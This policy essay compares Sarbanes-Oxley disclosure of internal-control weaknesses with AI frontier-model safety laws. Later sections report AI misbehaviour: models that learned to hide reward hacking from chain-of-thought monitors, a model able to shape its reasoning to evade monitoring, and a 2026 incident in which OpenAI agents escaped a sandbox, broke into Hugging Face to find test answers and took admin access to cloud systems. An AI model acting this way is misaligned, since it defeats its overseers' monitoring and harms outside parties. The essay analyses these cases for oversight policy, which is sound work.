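# Getting AI developers to disclose weaknesses in their own safety controls: lessons from Sarbanes-Oxley

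## Control weaknesses, Sarbanes-Oxley and today's AI disclosure laws

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 United States federal law, requires public companies to report on the internal controls behind their accounts. A company that finds a serious flaw in those controls must disclose it, even if every figure in the accounts is correct. A similar rule for artificial intelligence would require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to disclose gaps in the controls they rely on to prevent serious harm. None of the main AI laws in the United States or Europe contains exactly this rule. Accounting researchers have studied the financial version for two decades, and their findings are relevant to how to write one for AI and where it would probably go wrong.

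### Controls, weaknesses and incidents

An internal control is a procedure or check that an organization uses to make errors and misconduct less likely, or to catch them in time. For example, a company may require two people to approve each payment. An employee then needs an accomplice to pay a fictitious supplier, and a colleague may notice if someone types an extra zero. The *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), from the Center for Audit Quality, a body affiliated with the American accounting profession, describes a version in which the person who initiates a payment to a supplier may not also sign the check. It classes this as a preventive control. Detective controls find problems after they occur, as when someone compares the company's cash records with the bank's and looks into any difference.

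A safety control does the same job for harm from an AI model. Suppose a developer tests a new model in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet, and runs a monitor that raises an alert whenever the model tries to reach an outside machine. An engineer who receives the alert should stop the run. The control is the whole process, from monitor to engineer, and any step can fail. The developer may never have built the monitor, or may have built one that checks web traffic but ignores every other route out. A working monitor may send its alerts to someone who has left the company. All of these are control weaknesses, whether or not a model has ever tried to get out.

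An incident, by contrast, is an event, such as money leaving the company or the model reaching a real website. A weakness can last for years without causing an incident. Suppose the model does something that should set off the alert in one test run out of 200. If the alert is broken, the developer still has about a 60 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong in 100 runs (0.995^100 ≈ 0.61). A clean record over those 100 runs is therefore poor evidence that the control works. Incidents can also happen without any significant weakness, as when two approvers conspire. For this reason, US securities law requires only "reasonable assurance" from financial controls, which the Center for Audit Quality explains as the degree of assurance that would satisfy prudent officials in running their own affairs.

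Accounting rules grade control weaknesses by how likely an error is and how large it could be. The most serious grade, a material weakness, is a flaw or combination of flaws that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will fail to prevent a material misstatement or detect it in time. A misstatement is material, roughly, if it is big enough to matter to investors. A small actual error does not rule out a material weakness, because the same flaw might have let a large one through. Deloitte's *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* reproduces a letter in which staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, make this point to a company that had found an error in its accounts and judged it immaterial.

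A company can receive a clean audit opinion on its accounts and disclose a material weakness in the same year. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Sarbanes-Oxley created to supervise auditors, explains in *A Layperson’s Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)* that the auditor may have caught the errors and had the company correct them before publication. The published figures are then right, but the company did not catch the errors itself, and nobody outside audits its quarterly figures. An AI developer could be in the same position if an outside tester happened to find a hole that the developer's own checks had missed. The hole would cause no harm, but the same tester may not examine the developer's next model.

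The distinction between weakness and incident matters more for AI than for accounting, because an AI incident can cause irreversible harm such as death, whereas a company can correct a balance sheet. If developers had to report only incidents, the information would come late, and there would be very little of it if serious incidents are rare. A disclosure rule would instead need to define a reportable safety weakness, the AI counterpart of a material weakness, as a gap serious enough that the developer must report it before anything has gone wrong.

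### What Sarbanes-Oxley requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 in response to two corporate collapses. Enron, an energy trading company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, shortly after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits, in part by keeping debts in partnerships outside its accounts. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom disclosed that it had booked about $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments, which made its profits look far larger. Arthur Andersen had audited both companies.

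The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 already required every company that files with the SEC to maintain internal controls, and Ge and McVay (2005), in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, point out that Sarbanes-Oxley hardly changed that requirement. Congress added a duty to disclose weaknesses in those controls. Before 2002, they write, most companies had to reveal a significant control problem publicly only when they changed auditors. A commission set up after the frauds and business failures of the 1980s had recommended that managers report on controls every year, but Congress required this only in response to the scandals of 2001 and 2002.

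The PCAOB guide, which a member of the board wrote in 2006, says that under the older arrangement an auditor who found poor controls did more testing of the accounts, or "audited around" the flaw. The company therefore had little reason to repair it. When companies first had to report on their controls, much of what they spent went on documenting controls and fixing faults that had been there for years. The guide calls this deferred maintenance. The account is early and informal, but it suggests that a legal duty to maintain controls can leave a large backlog of weaknesses when nobody has to report on them.

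Two sections of the Act impose the reporting duties. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to personally certify each quarterly and annual report. They must confirm that they have evaluated the company's controls and reported their conclusions, and they must disclose significant changes to those controls. This duty began with reports for periods ending after August 29, 2002. The Act separately imposes criminal penalties on officers who knowingly sign a false certificate.

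Section 404 goes further. Section 404(a) requires management to assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting were effective at the end of the financial year, and to publish the result in the annual report. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to test those controls and give an opinion on them too. For larger companies, both requirements began with financial years ending after November 15, 2004. Congress has since exempted smaller companies and many newly listed ones from 404(b), so their investors may have only management's assessment of controls that management itself runs.

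The SEC's detailed rule, which FindLaw reproduces, requires management to name the framework it used to evaluate the company's controls, state whether the controls are effective, and disclose any material weakness it has identified. If there is even one, management may not conclude that the controls are effective. The company must also disclose, every quarter, any change that has materially affected its controls or is likely to. This quarterly duty partly fills a gap in the annual assessment, which describes conditions on a single day, so a weakness that a company finds in May and repairs by November does not count against its assessment at the end of December.

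Ge and McVay searched filings from August 2002 to November 2004, when only Section 302 applied, and found 261 companies that had reported at least one material weakness, with 493 separate deficiencies among them. Many were mundane, such as having too few qualified accountants, giving one person duties that two people should have split, or failing to reconcile the accounts properly. The advertising group Interpublic reported a weakness in how it processed and monitored transactions between its own subsidiaries, discussed the implications at length in its annual report, and described what it was changing. Weaknesses in AI safety controls may well be similarly ordinary, more like the unread inbox than an exotic failure of the model.

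### Restatements and the weaknesses nobody reported

Judging whether a disclosure rule works requires knowing about the weaknesses that companies hide or never find, as well as those they report. Only the reported ones can be counted directly, so researchers partly fill the gap with restatements, which are corrections to accounts that a company has already published.

Suppose a company reports revenue of $500 million for 2010 and its management declares its controls effective. In 2012 the company admits that $60 million of that revenue belonged to later years and restates its accounts. Since a material error got past the controls in 2010, they very probably had a material weakness, which the 2010 report did not mention. A researcher can take hundreds of companies that restated their accounts and check what each one's management said about its controls in the year of the error. The advance-warning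 rate is the share of these companies that reported the weakness before the failure came to light. Treating restatements as a sign of weak controls predates the Act. Ge and McVay cite a 1996 study that classified companies this way.

The Center for Audit Quality reports a 2009 comparison by the data firm Audit Analytics of companies that had declared their controls effective. The restatement rate was 46 percent higher among companies without an outside audit of their controls than among those with one. Taken at face value, this means a declaration of effectiveness was less reliable when no auditor had tested it. But the companies without an audit were mostly small, and small companies may restate more often for other reasons, such as a small accounting staff, so the figure cannot isolate the audit's effect.

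Restatements have further limits as evidence of undisclosed weaknesses. Some follow from a difficult judgment that sound controls would not have caught, or from a fraud in which several managers colluded, and counting these as hidden weaknesses overstates how often companies failed to disclose one. The data also miss weaknesses that never led to an error and those whose errors nobody noticed. Nor does a restatement show whether managers knew about a weakness and kept quiet or never looked for one. There are also fewer cases to study, since the most serious kind of restatement fell among the larger companies from 459 in 2005 to fewer than 100 a year in the 2010s, according to the Center for Audit Quality.

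AI safety has no established equivalent, since developers do not generally reissue a safety report when a control described in it turns out not to work. The nearest substitute is an incident or an outside tester's finding that reveals a control had been failing for some time. Such cases are few so far, and each takes some investigation to interpret.

### What the AI laws require

California was the first state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law draws on the work of an expert group that Newsom had commissioned. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), argues that AI companies are systematically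 opaque in areas that matter for policy, and recommends public disclosure, outside evaluation and the reporting of harmful events.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that brought it into line with the California law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois was the third state, and its SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on July 6, 2026. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its heavier duties, including a yearly outside audit, begin a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

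The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models.

Three proposals were pending in Congress at the start of December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to the news outlet Transformer in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act focuses on transparency and outside verification. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

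The state laws share three main duties, and the European code has a counterpart to each. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, their own account of how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report, with a summary of the risk assessments, by the time they release each new or substantially modified frontier model. Finally, they must tell a state agency about any critical safety incident. That term covers only events in which somebody has already suffered harm, except when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, call this exception a high bar, and the alert that goes to an abandoned inbox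 would not meet it.

None of the three duties requires developers to report known weaknesses periodically. A framework describes the controls a developer intends to have. A model report is published at release, so it omits weaknesses the developer discovers later, and an incident report is written only after an incident. Some other duties in the laws do recur on a schedule, and these come closer to periodic reporting of weaknesses.

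| Rule | What recurs | How it differs from a statement of known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, Section 404(a) | Yearly assessment of financial controls | It is one: management must disclose every material weakness it has identified |
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for internal model use, normally every three months; yearly review of the framework | Covers risk from internal use; no duty to list failing controls |
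| New York, RAISE Act | The same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | The disclosure statement covers identity, ownership and contacts |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments; yearly contact details; yearly outside audit from 2028 | The auditor reports departures from the Act; management makes no statement about its own controls |
| EU code of practice | Yearly review of the framework; updates to model reports | No grade equivalent to a material weakness and no public verdict on controls |
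| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Yearly outside compliance audit; continuing outside assessment of the largest developers | Outsiders judge the safeguards; the developer does not have to declare its own weaknesses |

California's quarterly summary is the closest equivalent now in force. Developers send it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it covers the risks from models they use in-house, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. A conscientious developer might well mention a broken control in the summary, but nothing requires it to. The developer can honestly conclude that the overall risk is low even when one safeguard is broken, because others compensate for it. Sarbanes-Oxley also lets a company consider other controls when it grades a weakness, but the company must disclose any weakness that is still material after that. New York's law, the *Responsible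 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), contains almost the same clause as California's. Illinois will require similar summaries, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

California and New York also forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk or whether it follows its framework. A developer that publicly said a control worked, knowing that it didn't, could be violating this ban. A developer that discovered the fault and said nothing about the control would be harder to hold liable. It might be breaching its duty to follow its own framework, but it has no express duty to report that breach.

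Illinois comes closest to the Sarbanes-Oxley model. From 2028, an outside auditor must check whether a large developer has complied with the Act, assess its internal controls for compliance, and explain each deviation in a report that the developer publishes in redacted form. Because the Act requires developers to follow their own frameworks, a safety control that exists only on paper could count as a deviation. How much the audits reveal will depend on how precisely developers write those frameworks. If a developer promises only "appropriate monitoring", an auditor will struggle to say that an alert that doesn't work violates the framework. The Act also has no counterpart to Section 404(a), which requires a company's executives to first put on record their own conclusion about its internal controls. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that California's legislators dropped an audit requirement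 from SB 53 before passing it.

A *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Representative Trahan, describes an audit much like the one in Illinois. For the very largest developers, a federally licensed independent verification organization with access to unredacted records would also continuously assess whether safeguards achieve an acceptable level of risk mitigation. The assessment would test whether controls are adequate as well as whether the developer has followed its own rules. Trahan has since revised the bill.

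Like American accounting law between 1977 and 2002, the state laws require companies to maintain controls but impose no general duty to report defects in them. The comparison is imperfect, since AI developers must at least publish their frameworks, and the Illinois audit will narrow the reporting gap. New York may be able to close it without a new statute. The RAISE Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services rulemaking power that Davis Wright Tremaine describes as broad, and the department could try to use it to require a regular statement of weaknesses.

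## Why a developer that finds a weakness may keep quiet

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer finds that a monitor's alerts have been going to an abandoned inbox for months. If no harm has followed, the state laws generally leave the company free to announce the fault, fix it quietly or do nothing. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the early 1980s, mostly among sellers and listed companies. They first argued that keeping quiet should not work.

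### When silence gives a company away

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed why a buyer should treat a seller's silence as bad news. Suppose many developers' safety controls range evenly in quality from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it, and customers pay in proportion to the score they expect. At first, customers assume a silent developer has an average score of 50, so every developer above 50 gains by proving its score. The developers that remain silent now average 25. Customers lower their guess to match, and the developers between 25 and 50 disclose too. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling, and if it worked reliably, there would be little need for a disclosure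 law.

The argument assumes that disclosure is free. Robert Verrecchia dropped that assumption in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose proving a score costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points. Unravelling then stops at 20, and developers with lower scores stay silent. Their scores are spread between 0 and 20, so customers pay each of them as if it had the average score of 10. A developer with a score of 15 stays quiet because it would keep only 5 after paying to prove its score, compared with 10 if it says nothing.

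Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), assumed that disclosure is free but that outsiders cannot tell whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose half the developers have never tested their controls, and their average score would be 50. Customers cannot tell them apart from developers that tested and disliked the result, so they assume every silent developer has the average score of the mixed group, about 41. Any developer that knows its score is below 41 therefore does better by staying silent. The larger the share of untested developers, the higher this average, and the more a developer with a low score gains from silence.

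Dye's case closely matches safety controls, since outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer has ever checked that an alert reaches anyone. Sarbanes-Oxley does not fully prevent companies from hiding weaknesses either, because companies that hide one, companies that looked carelessly and companies with sound controls all report their controls as "effective". Dye's reasoning also implies that a company has some incentive not to look, because it cannot be caught hiding a weakness it never found.

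### The costs of candor and silence

A company that has found a weakness can compare the expected cost of disclosing it with the expected cost of keeping quiet. Let D be the immediate cost of disclosing, such as lost customers, bad publicity or a fall in the share price. Let q be the chance that the weakness later surfaces anyway, through an accident, a leak or an outside test. If it does, a company that kept quiet loses L0 and a company that had disclosed loses L1. The company that kept quiet also pays a penalty F for concealment, but only if someone can prove that it knew, which has probability s.

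Candor then costs D + qL1 on average, and silence costs q(L0 + sF). Disclosure pays if

q(L0 + sF − L1) > D

If D = $20 million, q = 0.2, L0 = $100 million, L1 = $130 million, s = 0.5 and F = $1 million (all invented figures), disclosing the weakness would cost 20 + 0.2 × 130 = $46 million. Keeping quiet would cost 0.2 × (100 + 0.5 × 1) = $20.1 million, less than half as much, so a company that cares only about money would not disclose.

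L1, the later loss for a developer that disclosed, is set larger than L0, the loss for one that kept quiet, because penalties after a restatement were more likely for companies that had reported their weaknesses beforehand, according to the American Accounting Association. One possible reason is that a company that has reported a weakness can't claim it didn't know about it when the weakness does damage.

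While L1 exceeds L0 + sF, a higher chance of exposure makes disclosure more expensive relative to silence. If the weakness were certain to surface (q = 1), silence would cost $100.5 million and disclosure $150 million, so the gap would grow from about $26 million to almost $50 million. More inspections or better protection for whistleblowers would therefore not help if they only raised the chance of exposure. If disclosure cut the later loss to $60 million, silence would still be cheaper at q = 0.2, but at q = 0.5 disclosure would be slightly cheaper, at $50 million against $50.25 million. With the original figures, disclosure would be cheaper only if the penalty for concealment exceeded $260 million.

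The formula counts only the company's losses. A failed safety control may also hurt people who never dealt with the developer, and a company cannot lose more than it is worth, however great the harm. For the worst weaknesses, L0 is therefore far smaller than the harm to everyone else. The formula also omits the option of fixing the weakness quietly, which avoids D and lowers q. This may be the most tempting option, and it does at least remove the weakness. But outsiders never learn that earlier safety tests relied on a broken monitor, and other developers with the same fault get no warning.

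### What companies with known weaknesses reported

Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated their accounts and whose errors they could link to weak controls. Only 32.4 percent of these companies had reported a material weakness in their Section 404 reports for the misstated years. The rest had declared their controls effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that reported a weakness fell over the years.

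Every company in the sample had a weakness, so better controls cannot explain the fall. Companies may have repaired the obvious faults in the first years, leaving those that were harder to spot, or managers may have learned that staying silent had few consequences. Either way, Rice and Weber see a reason to doubt that the general decline in reported weaknesses reflected better controls, and the SEC had voiced the same doubt.

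The 32.4 percent depends on how the researchers chose their sample. *Disclosure behavior of non-restating firms* (Janssen, 2018), a master's thesis that repeats the study on later data, puts the original sample at 488 observations from November 2004 to the end of 2009. For companies that had given no warning, Rice and Weber checked by hand whether the company later blamed the error on its controls, and they dropped the 22 percent of cases in which they could not confirm the link. This guards against counting an honest misjudgment as a hidden weakness, but it also removes any company that hid a weakness and never admitted it, so the true rate of warning may be lower.

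Global Compliance News (2015) describes a follow-up by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu that covered 659 companies that restated their accounts up to the end of 2010. Of these, 134 (20 percent) had reported weaknesses before announcing the restatement, 314 admitted a weakness only afterwards, and 211 never did. Excluding those 211 raises the rate to 30 percent, close to the original result. Janssen treated every serious restatement up to 2016 as proof of a weakness and found that 427 of 1,816 (24 percent) followed a warning. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies therefore seem to have given advance warning in between a fifth and a third of cases, depending on what counts as evidence of a weakness.

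Rice and Weber also compared the companies that reported with those that did not. Their study did not separately test each explanation in the table. The explanations are plausible interpretations, and Janssen discusses several of them.

| Factor | Link with reporting | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Need for outside capital | Less likely | Disclosure makes borrowing and selling shares more expensive |
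| Larger company | Less likely | Unclear; later data point the other way |
| High non-audit fees paid to the auditor | Less likely | The auditor has other business to protect |
| Large audit firm | Less likely | The auditor can check the figures directly and work around the weak control |
| Greater auditor effort | More likely | More testing finds more faults |
| Recent change of management or auditor | More likely | Newcomers can blame their predecessors |
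| Financial distress | More likely | Investors and auditors look harder, or the faults are worse |
| Earlier weaknesses or restatements | More likely | The company is already under suspicion |

Most of these links held up in Janssen's larger sample, but the one with company size did not. Rice and Weber had found a weak negative link, whereas Janssen found a positive one. It was statistically significant when Janssen used only the years Rice and Weber had studied. Janssen did not repeat their manual check, so the two samples differ, and the effect of size is best treated as unknown.

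A company has to find a weakness before it can choose to hide it, and the data show only whether the company reported it. If companies had found 90 percent of their weaknesses and reported 36 percent of those, they would have reported 32.4 percent of all their weaknesses. The result would be the same if they had found 36 percent and reported 90 percent of those. Heavier penalties for concealment would do the most good in the first case, and better testing in the second.

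Rice and Weber ran further analyses to separate the factors that affect detection from those that affect disclosure. Some factors should matter mainly at one step. A company that is about to sell shares is probably no worse than others at finding faults, but it has more reason to hide them. An auditor who spends more hours will probably find more faults. A change of management could affect either step, since a new finance chief may notice faults that the previous one missed and can also blame the previous one for them. From patterns like these across companies, Rice and Weber conclude that incentives play a part in both detection and disclosure.

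Studying only companies that restated their accounts also limits the findings, as Rice and Weber acknowledge. A company that reports a weakness may attract extra scrutiny, correct its figures before publication and never need to restate. The sample leaves out such companies, which makes companies in general look more secretive than they are. This makes the result for large audit firms especially doubtful. If those firms are good at catching errors at companies whose weak controls they know about, their clients' remaining restatements will come mostly from weaknesses the firms missed.

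Janssen tried to look beyond companies that had restated their accounts by adding 1,385 cases in which a company disclosed a weakness and did not restate. Most of the same factors still distinguished these companies from the ones that kept quiet. But all the quiet companies in this comparison had restated, because nobody has a list of companies that hid a weakness and were never found out.

### Which of these pressures apply to AI developers

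The need for capital applies most directly to AI developers. Training frontier models is extremely expensive, and a developer in a funding round has the same reason to postpone bad news as a company about to issue shares. The pressure to postpone it would also be strongest when the developer is growing fastest, which is roughly when outsiders would most want to know about its controls.

Non-audit fees have a looser counterpart in AI. An outside group that tests a developer's models may sell it other services, hope for another contract or depend on it for early access to the next model. Any of these could make the group slower to call a fault serious. Auditor effort has hardly any counterpart yet, because no state requires an outside audit before Illinois's requirement begins in 2028. Until then, finding weaknesses is mostly up to developers and the testers they invite.

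In accounting, new managers report more weaknesses, but founders, who have no predecessor to blame, still run several of the leading AI developers. A newly hired head of safety would be freer to report them, if the chief executive allowed it. The link with financial distress probably doesn't apply to AI developers, because their investors have often expected years of losses, whereas a loss at an established manufacturer is a warning sign.

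Ignorance is probably a bigger part of the problem in AI than in accounting. Auditors have a well-established way to check whether someone reconciled a bank account, but nobody has yet devised tests for some AI safety controls. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the reasoning it sets down before giving an answer. Developers read this reasoning to catch misbehavior, so a model that can shape it at will is harder to monitor. According to Cheng, nobody knew about this ability when the model was released because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist. Google therefore could not have disclosed it. The lack of tests also helps a developer that does know of a weakness, because outsiders will find its silence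 just as easy to excuse.

### Why developers volunteer some failures

Developers sometimes report failures that no law requires them to disclose. Google did so on October 13, 2026, when it published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) alongside a technical report on its new model. The company described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning.

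The mistake matters because it can teach a model to hide its tricks from a monitor. Training rewards a model for completing tasks, and the model may find a trick that earns the reward without doing the work, such as altering a test so that faulty code passes. Researchers call this reward hacking. A model often mentions the trick in its reasoning, where a monitor can catch it. If training punishes the mention, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the trick or by using it without mentioning it.

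In Google's run, the model mostly learned to stop writing about its hacks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes, says that hacking-related language fell 61 percent over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose 26 percent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. Anyone judging the model by its written reasoning alone would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This comparison supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, though it involves only two runs.

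Other developers can learn from this disclosure, but it did Google little harm. The run was small and, according to the report, was not part of any production model, so no customer had relied on the damaged reasoning. The result also supports Google's stated policy of not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. In the formula, D was close to zero, or even negative if Google gained from the announcement. A developer can disclose every failure of this kind and still keep quiet about a broken control on a model that millions of people use.

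Anthropic's admissions of similar errors probably did it more harm. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought) uses Anthropic's own published documents to describe three incidents. One involved Claude Opus 4, a model the company had released. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, credits Anthropic and the independent evaluator METR with clarifying what happened in that case. It also warns that errors of this type could be fatal once models are more dangerous. D can include public criticism like that in the title. A developer that had made the same errors and said nothing would have escaped this criticism.

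Reputation is the most obvious reason for a developer to disclose a weakness anyway. A developer that admits small faults may seem more believable when it says that its large controls work. But this helps only if people notice, and developers do not always act as if they expect that. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that sets out a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. Google had promised this kind of transparency at an international summit in Seoul less than a year earlier. By October 2026 it was publishing a detailed safety report, but California had by then made some reporting at release compulsory, so the change cannot be credited to reputation alone.

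Policy influence may matter more when governments are writing rules. A company that shows it can report problems voluntarily has a better case against strict regulation, and one that publishes evidence against a risky training method may persuade regulators to adopt its own practice as the standard. Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon two days after President Trump gathered the heads of AI companies to sign a joint safety agreement, according to *Google Unveils a New AI Model, but Is in No Hurry to Release It to the Public* (Ginzburg, 2026), a Hebrew-language report on the Israeli news site ynet. The timing is only circumstantial evidence that Google was trying to influence policy. If that is the motive, companies may become less candid once the rules are settled.

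Developers have some reason to disclose because many safety researchers want to publish, and a developer that suppresses their results may lose them to a rival. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the company's interpretability team reported that most of Gemini's safety-related behavior seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (in which a model learns from example answers), not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The result surprised the team, which thought it important to share with other safety researchers. Scientists normally want to share such results, and this probably accounts for many voluntary disclosures. But it works best for interesting findings. Reporting that an alert goes to the wrong inbox would do little for a researcher's career, though that may be the more dangerous fault.

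Fear of leaks is the one motive that could lead a developer to disclose a weakness that is both dull and damaging. If dozens of employees know about a broken control, the company may expect the story to come out and prefer to tell it first. This fear explains little about Google's disclosure, since outsiders would probably never have heard of a small experimental run. A likely leak also gives a developer a reason to disclose only if the public, customers or courts are harder on developers that hide a weakness than on those that admit it. Among companies that restated their accounts, those that had admitted weaknesses seem to have been treated more harshly than those that had hidden them. There are still too few cases to tell whether the same is true for AI developers.

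## Defining the weakness that must be reported

Lawmakers must define which weaknesses a developer has to report before they can penalize developers for failing to report them or reward developers for doing so. American accounting regulators needed two attempts to write the equivalent definition for financial controls.

### Three grades and two tests

US auditing rules sort flaws in financial controls into three grades. The mildest is a control deficiency, such as a supervisor's failure to sign one month's bank reconciliation. A significant deficiency is important enough to deserve the attention of the people who oversee the company's financial reporting, usually the board's audit committee. A material weakness is the most severe grade, and the only one a company must disclose to the public. Section 302 requires executives to report significant deficiencies only to the auditor and the audit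 committee.

The grade reflects both the likelihood and the possible size of a misstatement. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year, and one clerk can change suppliers' bank details without anyone's approval. If the clerk handles only $20,000 of payments a year, the flaw is minor, however easy it would be to exploit. If the clerk handles $30 million, it is probably a material weakness, even if the clerk is honest and has never made a mistake. The grade could be less severe if the treasurer compares every large payment with a signed contract, which accountants call a compensating control. Under PCAOB rules, a compensating control counts only if it is precise enough to catch a material error, so a glance at the monthly total would not count.

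The PCAOB changed the wording of the likelihood test in 2007. Its first standard, issued in 2004 and quoted by Ge and McVay, required "more than a remote likelihood" of a material misstatement. The replacement, Auditing Standard No. 5, required a "reasonable possibility". Formally, the two phrases mean the same thing. Both come from an older accounting rule on uncertain losses, which sorts future events into remote, reasonably possible and probable, so anything more than remote is at least reasonably possible. The PCAOB made the change because some auditors and companies had taken "more than remote" to include errors far less likely than the board intended.

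In 2007 the board also loosened the definition of a significant deficiency, the middle grade. The 2004 definition covered flaws that left more than a remote likelihood of a misstatement that was "more than inconsequential". The test since 2007 has been whether the flaw merits the attention of those who oversee the accounts. An AI regulator should expect similar trouble with any threshold defined in words, and worked examples would probably help more than better wording.

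### What companies told investors

Of the 261 companies in Ge and McVay's sample, 110 reported one material weakness, 95 reported two and 56 reported more. The table groups the 493 weaknesses by type, and its right-hand column describes what a similar fault might look like at an AI developer.

| Type of weakness | Number | Possible counterpart at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Particular accounts, such as inventory or income tax | 119 | A faulty safeguard against one kind of misuse |
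| Too few trained staff | 82 | Nobody on call who can interpret a monitor's alerts |
| Period-end reporting and accounting policies | 68 | Rushed checks before a release |
| Revenue recognition | 55 | Loose rules for deciding that a model has reached a dangerous capability |
| Segregation of duties | 45 | The team that builds a model also approves its release |
| Account reconciliation | 45 | Nobody compares a monitor's log with what the model did |
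| Subsidiaries | 35 | Weak controls at a contractor that runs tests |
| Senior management | 23 | Executives who overrule safety staff to meet a deadline |
| Technology | 14 | Faulty access permissions |
| No detail | 7 | |

Only seven entries had no detail, but the rest varied widely. Some companies listed each weakness separately. Others wrote so vaguely that Ge and McVay could not tell how many weaknesses they had, so they counted each problem the company discussed as a separate weakness. The total of 493 therefore depends partly on how companies wrote their disclosures.

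A specific disclosure can also leave out the main problem. Symbol Technologies reported a material weakness in how it recorded revenue, explaining that the process needed "substantial manual intervention" and relied on several departments. According to Ge and McVay, the company had also schemed to raise its quarter-end revenue by shipping distributors more products than they needed, and the SEC described it as obsessed with meeting financial projections. An investor who read about the manual process would not have guessed that the managers were the larger problem. An AI developer could similarly report that a monitor "requires additional tuning" when the larger problem is that executives keep releasing models before testing is finished.

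### Four triggers in state law

The state AI laws do not grade weaknesses by severity. They require a report only after one of four events has happened. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) says that California, New York and Illinois define these events identically.

Three of the four triggers require actual harm. A developer must report a loss of control over a model, or unauthorized access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and the laws limit that term to risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Under these three triggers, a developer whose model weights were stolen would therefore not have to report the theft until it caused such harm.

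The remaining trigger covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls. The developer has to report the deception only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The first serious test of the triggers came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. To measure this accurately, it had switched off the filters that normally block such behavior and relied on a sandbox to isolate the models. The models were running as agents, taking long series of actions without a person directing each step. Some of them escaped the sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to OpenAI's test.

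| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents passing messages to one another and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the evaluation can continue |
| July 16 | Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the intrusion itself, discloses it |
| July 19 | Agents gain administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems |
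| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| August 10 | A California official tells a legislative hearing that the event did not meet the reporting threshold |

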